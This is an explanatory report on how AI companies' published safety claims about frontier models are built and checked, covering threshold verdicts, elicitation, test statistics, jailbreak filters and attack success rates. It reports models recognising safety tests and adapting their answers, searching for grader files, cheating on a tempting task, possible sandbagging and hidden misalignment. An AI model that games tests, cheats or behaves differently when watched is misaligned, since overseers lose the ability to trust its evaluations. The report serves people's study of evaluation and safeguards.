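# How published safety claims about frontier AI models shape release decisions, governance and public trust

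## What a published safety claim is

A published safety claim is a public statement by an AI company that one of its models is safe enough. The company may say that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, that its risks are under control, or that it is fit for release. Most such claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The developers of these models also do much of the testing for dangerous abilities, so regulators, customers and the public depend heavily on what the developers choose to publish.

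Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains a typical example. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." A model would cross that threshold if it could substitute for the specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's reasons were that the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. The company held this conclusion "with some uncertainty."

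Several groups act on that sentence. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations. It also makes such assessments to meet its duties under California and European Union rules. Customers deciding whether to trust the model with their work may read the card or a news story about it.

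### Scores and verdicts

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, written for a leading machine-learning conference. They define a safety claim as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about the reduction of its risks to society, that is likely to influence governance, standards or purchasing. An assertion can meet this definition even if its authors did not intend that influence. A model qualifies if its training took more computation than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or California's of 10²⁶. A smaller model also qualifies if the authors report testing it for autonomous cyberattack, self-replication, strategic deception or help with weapons of mass destruction.

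The definition depends on the difference between a descriptive statement (the model scored X) and a normative one (the model is safe enough). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many descriptive statements. In one test, the model had to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, a task OpenAI uses as a stand-in for some biological design skills. Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI had set 0.600 as an "indicative threshold." Anyone with the data and the model could check the score by rerunning the test. But setting the threshold at 0.600 already requires judgment, and OpenAI calls its choice preliminary.

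A normative statement goes further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the card, states the company's belief that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release." Tests alone cannot produce that conclusion. Someone at OpenAI also had to decide which harms are severe and how much residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, the company may accept.

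Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish normative claims from descriptive ones by how they are used. A claim is normative if the authors use it in their abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue for a deployment decision, for the crossing of a threshold or for the adequacy of safeguards. The same number can therefore be descriptive in one context and normative in another. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The figure is descriptive on its own, but it supports a safety claim when OpenAI uses it as part of the case for releasing the model.

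Companies also publish judgments about thresholds that are not reassuring. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. This made the claim about safeguards necessary, because the company's own rules forbid releasing such a model without them.

### Five types of claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types and list what an independent researcher would need in order to check each one. Their examples are illustrative, and they don't attribute them to any particular company.

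| Type | Example | Material needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests | The prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the exact model version, the scoring rules |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | The training settings, the reward model that scored answers during training, the test software, a copy of the base model |
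| Red-team summary | Outside testers who tried to misuse the model found no help toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, the scope of the test set |
| Controllability | A model trained on a written set of principles refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the text of the principles, the scoring rules, a copy of the model |
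| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications, the scoring criteria |

Three of the five examples are bare percentages. Under the paper's own definition, these become safety claims only when somebody uses them to argue for a conclusion, so the table applies the definition loosely. The table does show how checking differs between claims. A researcher needs files to check a refusal rate, but to check that a model "poses low risk," she also needs to know who made the judgment and by what standard. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that weightier claims like this are usually the hardest to check.

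Company claims tend to mix the types. Anthropic's statement about CB-2 drew on automated tests, a planning exercise with biologists, and red teaming in which experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, defined as specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Vishwarupe and colleagues have another list that suits such cases better because it sorts claims by their conclusion: the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, it does or does not cross a threshold, its safeguards are adequate, the residual risk is acceptable, or the testing was good enough to support release.

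A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. For example, Anthropic ran part of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called test awareness. OpenAI lists test awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for Astra, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend.

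### The documents

Companies make these claims in three main kinds of document, and the meaning of a claim in one often depends on another.

In a safety framework, a company sets out which capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them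 contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a planned release.

Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Revisions can change the thresholds. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the higher of the two weapons thresholds concerned substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. In version 3.4, it concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs to include the framework's version number.

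A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Most claims about individual models appear there. Google's equivalent is the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that model cards should give essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google DeepMind has also published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro fared under its safety framework, so readers may have to look outside the model card for claims about the framework's thresholds. Companies can change cards after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and had logged six changes by the end of that month, including corrected scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong settings.

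A risk report is a periodic document in which a company makes its case for how much risk remains from all its current models. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. These reports also cover some internal deployment, meaning the company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it has released the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current form of its policy, gives its overall ratings in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low." It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." It rated help with new chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty."

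The public version of a risk report omits some material. Anthropic allows itself to redact material for reasons of law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. An outside reviewer, meaning a person or organization that examines a company's safety claims but is not employed by it, may see more. METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review the February report's section on automated research.

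Checking a single claim can mean reading several of these documents, because a later one may revise a rating given in an earlier one. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic based part of its reassurance on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions). Three weeks later Anthropic published its next risk report, in which, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. Anthropic repeated the new rating in the September card and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

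### A short history

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Safety frameworks, which address catastrophic risk, came later. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks, and four more joined afterward. Fortune (2025) reported that Google also renewed a promise at the summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. By then California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU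 had a code of practice under its AI Act that asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk.

### How a claim takes effect

Published safety claims most directly affect the release decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and went ahead once it judged them sufficient.

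For a regulator, a company's claim is evidence about a product the regulator may be unable to test. Courts become involved when somebody alleges that a claim was false or that a company broke its own published rules. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework also breaks the law.

The public and most customers see these claims in shortened form. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI condensed the card into seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026). Six days later it added a warning to the full card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The overview dated September 3 does not include this warning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) then relayed the company's account to people who work with technology in education, attributing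 the central finding to OpenAI.

Not publishing a safety claim can also have effects. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card and told Fortune in early April that one was "forthcoming." Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers wrote to the company that August, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and objecting that the card, when it came, gave no substantive detail about outside testing. Google DeepMind answered that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those it made at Seoul.

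## How test results become a claim that a model is below a danger threshold

A claim such as "Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" is the conclusion of a chain of reasoning that relies on human judgment at every step except measuring the model's performance on tests. The company describes a way its model could contribute to a catastrophe, works out what ability the model would need, and sets a threshold for that ability. It then picks test tasks, tries to bring out the model's best performance, and compares the scores with cut-offs. Experts interpret the results, and the company publishes the claim.

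Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 has enough detail to follow the CB-2 claim from start to finish.

### From a scenario to a threshold

CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon but can't recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic worries that a model could do the specialist's job. The threshold therefore rests on a judgment that scarce expertise is what holds weapons programs back. If the barrier were something else, such as manufacturing, the threshold would be in the wrong place, and good test results would not reveal the mistake.

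A model can be below every threshold its developer has set and still be dangerous in a way the developer didn't consider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which reviews each stage of risk management, notes that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The CB-2 threshold is described in words, and no test score corresponds to replacing a specialist across a whole project. So Anthropic had to choose tasks to stand in for that work.

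### Scores above the cut-offs

Anthropic ran two automated tests for CB-2 with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment whose purpose is hidden. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones with the highest possible scores. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set two cut-offs for the model's average performance to beat, the 75th percentile of this group and its best performer.

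The people had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It made eight attempts. It passed the lower cut-off on both design and prediction. On prediction it also passed the 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best person. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on tasks of this kind.

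The other test used 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model had to estimate whether each variant would assemble properly. The cut-off was the score of ESM-2, a specialized protein model. Mythos 5.1, which had to rely on reasoning alone, beat that score and got the highest score of any model Anthropic tested under that condition.

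Mythos 5.1 scored above a cut-off on both automated tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it was below the danger threshold. Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that could replace a top weapons specialist would have to do well on them, but a model that does well could still be a poor replacement. Such a test is therefore reassuring only if the model fails it. Because Mythos 5.1 passed both, the claim that it was below the threshold depended on human experts' assessment of the model.

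### Where judgment takes over

In the expert red teaming, specialists in chemical and biological defense developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

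The results of a planning exercise run by Frontier Design Group and Anthropic are harder to reconcile with a below-threshold claim. The exercise paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a generalist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

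Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, which seems to count against the verdict because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. But the specialists noticed technical problems that the model missed, including a tradeoff between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. The specialists also used the model, so the exercise didn't compare a generalist using the model with an unaided world-leading specialist.

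Anthropic based its conclusion that the model was below the threshold on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it converged on the same design however people prompted it. It built on a user's framing instead of challenging it, and reassured users about obstacles until they pushed back. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited. It also gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and some of its dose and yield figures turned out to be guesses.

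These are sensible reasons to doubt that the model could replace a specialist, who is valuable partly for knowing when a plan will fail. But none of them has a score or a cut-off, so Anthropic's experts had to use their judgment to conclude that the weaknesses outweighed the automated results and the planning exercise. Another panel could weigh the same evidence differently.

### Three verdicts that sound alike

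"Below the threshold" can cover claims of quite different strength.

A model is *shown to be below* a threshold if it clearly fails at something that any model above the threshold could do, even after testers have tried hard to make it succeed. That result would justify releasing the model without the safeguards that the threshold triggers, but only until the model or the tools available to it improve.

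Saying that tests found no sign that a model is above a danger threshold is a weaker claim than saying it is below, because a bad test would also find no sign of danger. The weaker claim justifies a release with existing precautions and further testing. Early warnings can show that a model is approaching a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the dangerous-capability tests that eight companies had reported by late 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the company's cyber thresholds, but it had crossed an alert level for one of them. Reporting only that it had not reached the thresholds would have been accurate but misleading.

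*Cannot be ruled out* means the evidence doesn't settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. That uncertainty justifies acting as if it has. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of weapons help covered by its "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

Anthropic similarly concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may cross the CB-1 threshold" for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applied the matching safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade manufacturers' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.

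The CB-2 verdict is stronger than "no sign of being above" the threshold but weaker than "shown to be below" it. Anthropic found specific weaknesses in the model but can't say how far below the threshold it is. In June 2026, Anthropic had called its CB-2 verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The September verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends partly on the June one, because Anthropic argued that the new model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the threshold.

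Comparing a model with a stronger one that has already been assessed saves work. Anthropic also did this for Claude Sonnet 5, which it placed below its threshold for automated research because the model scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. But any error in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

### What zero successes can show

Some threshold claims rest on a model failing every trial of a dangerous task. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails 50 independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would therefore still fail all 50 trials in about one in 20 such tests.

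Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound. The exact bound for *n* trials without a success is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Independent trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The small samples matter most for claims like CB-2. None of the three chemists gave the model a 4, but even if they were a random sample of chemists with similar expertise, up to 63% of such chemists might. Likewise, if a model fails all eight attempts at a task, as many as 31% of further attempts might succeed.

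Small success rates can matter too, because an attacker can try again. At a 5.8% success rate, 20 independent attempts have about a 70% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker still has to recognize the success, which may be hard in biology but is often easy in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten attempts at each of five tasks give less evidence about other tasks than one attempt at each of 50 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. The bound holds only for the tasks, tools, prompts and model version tested, so 3,000 failures with a bad prompt are little evidence of what the model could do with a good one.

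### Poor stand-ins, weak elicitation and saturated tests

A test task may poorly represent the real harm. Anthropic is dropping the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. Its automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic also warns that short, bounded tests may not capture the risk from a model that makes all biological research a little more productive.

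OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with a model built for long tasks. After incidents in internal use, it paused the model's internal deployment and turned the failures it observed into new tests. It found that better results on these tests went along with safer behavior in real use. OpenAI recommends that tests match the kind and length of tasks a model will get once deployed. This is harder for catastrophic misuse, because companies have few real cases to copy and can't safely act out the whole scenario.

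A model can score misleadingly low even on a good task if testers don't draw out its full ability. When Anthropic repeated its RNA test, it gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded attempts by an older model as examples, 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and two million tokens. The model improved on every measure, so its results in the standard test were not the best it could do. Anthropic doesn't claim to have measured the model's best performance in its other tests either, and describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

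The expert exercises had a different elicitation problem: most participants used the earlier helpful-only version, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses behind its CB-2 verdict were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. The company saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but said the difference modestly reduced its confidence. Better prompting and tools reduced the weaknesses somewhat, although the shortage of new ideas remained "even with persistent effort."

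Other tests have become too easy, or "saturated," as researchers call it. When models score far above the experts on a virology test, a company can no longer learn much from a higher score about how close the models are to a threshold. Anthropic has also stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

A saturated test can leave a company unable to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. These reasons are fair, but they also mean that the test could no longer support a claim that the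 model was below the threshold, since the result would have been just as inconclusive if the model had crossed it.

In a passage that Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes more broadly that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct." One reason it gives is that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

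### Test awareness

Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the testers would score them. Evaluators saw awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic said this did not undermine its safety assessment but was an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

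The trend continued in 2026. OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased in o3 and its newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarized a report by The Decoder that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect.

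Models differ in how they behave when they know they are being tested. In November, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave that Claude model and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, a task that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Each model was tested with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work "very tentative," and it covers only one task, but it suggests that one model's response to being tested may not predict its successor's.

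Test awareness can make a model look less safe as well as safer, depending on what the model thinks the testers want. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests checked how a model responds to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved scores substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

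Most of this evidence concerns how models behave. For claims about dangerous abilities, the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so the absence of suspicious remarks there is less reassuring. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and listed this as a limitation of its case on misaligned models.

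Companies can partly get around the problem of models recognizing tests by studying real use. OpenAI uses recent conversations with its models to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, and regards this evidence as less vulnerable to test awareness. The method works best for everyday misbehavior, since ordinary conversations reveal little about whether a model could replace a weapons specialist.

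### When several imperfect tests add up

Companies respond to these criticisms that they don't rely on any single test. Anthropic says its automated tests are not sufficient for a verdict on models as capable as Mythos 5.1, so it adds expert exercises. This can be a good argument, but it is weaker if the tests would all fail for the same reason.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is above a danger threshold. It runs three tests, each of which would miss such a model 30% of the time, and all three place the model below the threshold. If the tests' errors are independent, the probability that the model is really above the threshold falls to about 0.7%. If one flaw, such as weak elicitation, would cause all three tests to miss it together, the probability falls only to about 7%, even though the published results would look the same.

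Anthropic's August risk report contains an example of this reasoning. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models is "very unlikely," based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." These draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests of the current models. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. But if models' awareness of being tested has distorted alignment tests for several generations, it weakens both the argument from past experience and the one from current tests.

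The supporting tests also need to be capable of showing that a model is dangerous. A test that a dangerous model would probably also have passed adds almost no support for the claim, however many other tests the company runs. The company also has to count results that suggest the model is above the threshold.

By these standards, the CB-2 claim has moderate support. Experts, generalists and Anthropic's science fellows worked on different tasks and reported many of the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that one odd task or reviewer produced the result. However, most of them used the same helpful-only version of the model, so a problem with that version could have affected all the exercises. The automated scores and the planning exercise give some reason to think the model is closer to the threshold than "does not cross" suggests. The evidence supports the narrower statement that,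 with Anthropic's setup, the model did not show that it could replace a world-leading specialist.

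## How claims about safeguards are supported

A company that can't show its model is below a danger threshold can still argue that the model is safe to release because safeguards would stop people from using the dangerous ability. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies had little need for this argument because they described their models as too weak to help anyone much with a biological weapon. Within about three months, four of them stopped saying this about their most capable models.

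### From "too weak" to "safeguarded"

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who used Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, and every plan contained critical failures. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, and biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially raised the risk at some stages of the process. Anthropic therefore could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, though it could for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which raised scores to 1.70 times the internet-only level.

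OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on July 17. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution. It gave the same reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

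According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, Google DeepMind first said that a model's safety depended on safeguards in August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The same month, xAI announced that Grok 4, which it had released in July, needed safeguards against biological misuse.

These companies were saying that their models might be dangerous, so their safeguards matter, and an outsider would have to check more than the model. Tests of a model can support a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous, but a claim about safeguards covers a whole operation, including filters, staff, suppliers and computer security, and can become false even if the model doesn't change. Safeguards now affect release dates too. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready, according to *Anthropic's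 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of that name.

### What the claim has to show

To call a dangerous model adequately safeguarded, a company has to show that its safeguards recognize and stop dangerous requests, cover every way people can access the model, and hold up against someone who keeps trying to get around them. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters. A failure in any one of these areas can make the other protections ineffective.

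Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was the first full public argument of this kind. The main safeguard it describes is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block those related to weapons. Anthropic backed up the classifiers with rewards for people who report ways around them, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and a process for fixing the classifiers quickly.

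The argument assumes that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about a "universal" jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field and leaves the answers detailed and accurate, and much less about a trick that works once. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might instead get a useful plan in one short session, and said it had less confidence in its safeguards in that case. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this possibility deserves more weight because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems that a single conversation could solve.

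### Do the filters stop dangerous requests?

Before release, Anthropic's filters caught every item from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. On two public sets of questions about hazardous biology, they caught 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic hadn't expected 100% on these, because the sets leave out the most dangerous material. It also used known jailbreak methods to disguise 25 harmful questions, producing about 10,000 test prompts, and the filters stopped 99.7% of them. That is a good result against known jailbreak methods, but much weaker evidence about other questions, since all the prompts came from the same 25.

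People are harder to stop than a fixed list of prompts. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked volunteers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

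Both results concern earlier filters. Anthropic deployed smaller ones, tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and warned that these changes might make them easier to get around.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than answers from a model without safeguards. On the other question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. But participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, which Anthropic thinks explains much of the difference. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker would have to settle for poor answers.

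Since somebody will eventually get through, the claim also depends on how fast the company can repair its filters. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a filter on variations of attacks it had already seen, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, though testing and deploying it could take hours or days. The new filter also blocked 21.5% of the harmless requests in one set of biology questions, up from 17.9%.

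In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation since May 2025. It also said that fixing the ones testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. One of the layers in its 2025 argument was offline monitoring, a slower review of past traffic, which it had since cut back because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The absence of known public jailbreaks is encouraging, but it partly depends on how well Anthropic can search for them. thezvi concluded from the August report that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

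### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Companies and researchers often summarize this kind of testing as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates to judge which model is safer are meaningless, because the two rates measure different things or measure them badly.

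One published study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack. But its own attack collected 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival attack got a single answer. If one try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore couldn't show which attack was better.

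Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful answers. They gave an older model, Llama 2, 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, using settings that made its answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Another study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best jailbreak may have achieved little more than repeating a plain request.

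Some of the 160 test requests also didn't clearly break AI companies' usage policies, as they were supposed to. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine looks unsafe in the test results, though it may have done nothing wrong.

The last problem is the judge, usually another AI model, that decides whether an answer is harmful. Suppose an attack truly succeeds at a rate *a*, and the judge recognizes a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures. The expected reported rate is then

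*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first model's answers, the measured rate will be 60%. If the judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second model's answers, the measured rate will be 46%. The second model will look safer, although the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

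These problems affect company claims. Astra's higher refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests shows an improvement over its predecessor only if both models faced the same prompts with the same number of tries, and the judge was about equally accurate on both. Anthropic's 99.7% is a rate per prompt, so 392 independent tries would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. One success wouldn't give Anthropic's imagined attacker the dozens of answers he needs, but 99.7% is less reassuring than it sounds when someone has time for many tries.

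None of this makes red teaming useless. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

### Layered filters and traffic that avoids them

Companies often answer doubts about one filter by adding another, an approach they call "defense in depth." The added protection depends on how much the second filter catches that the first one misses.

Suppose two filters each stop 95% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, the second stops 95% of whatever gets past the first, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% gets through. If the same requests get past both filters, 5% gets through, the same as with one filter. Real pairs usually fall in between.

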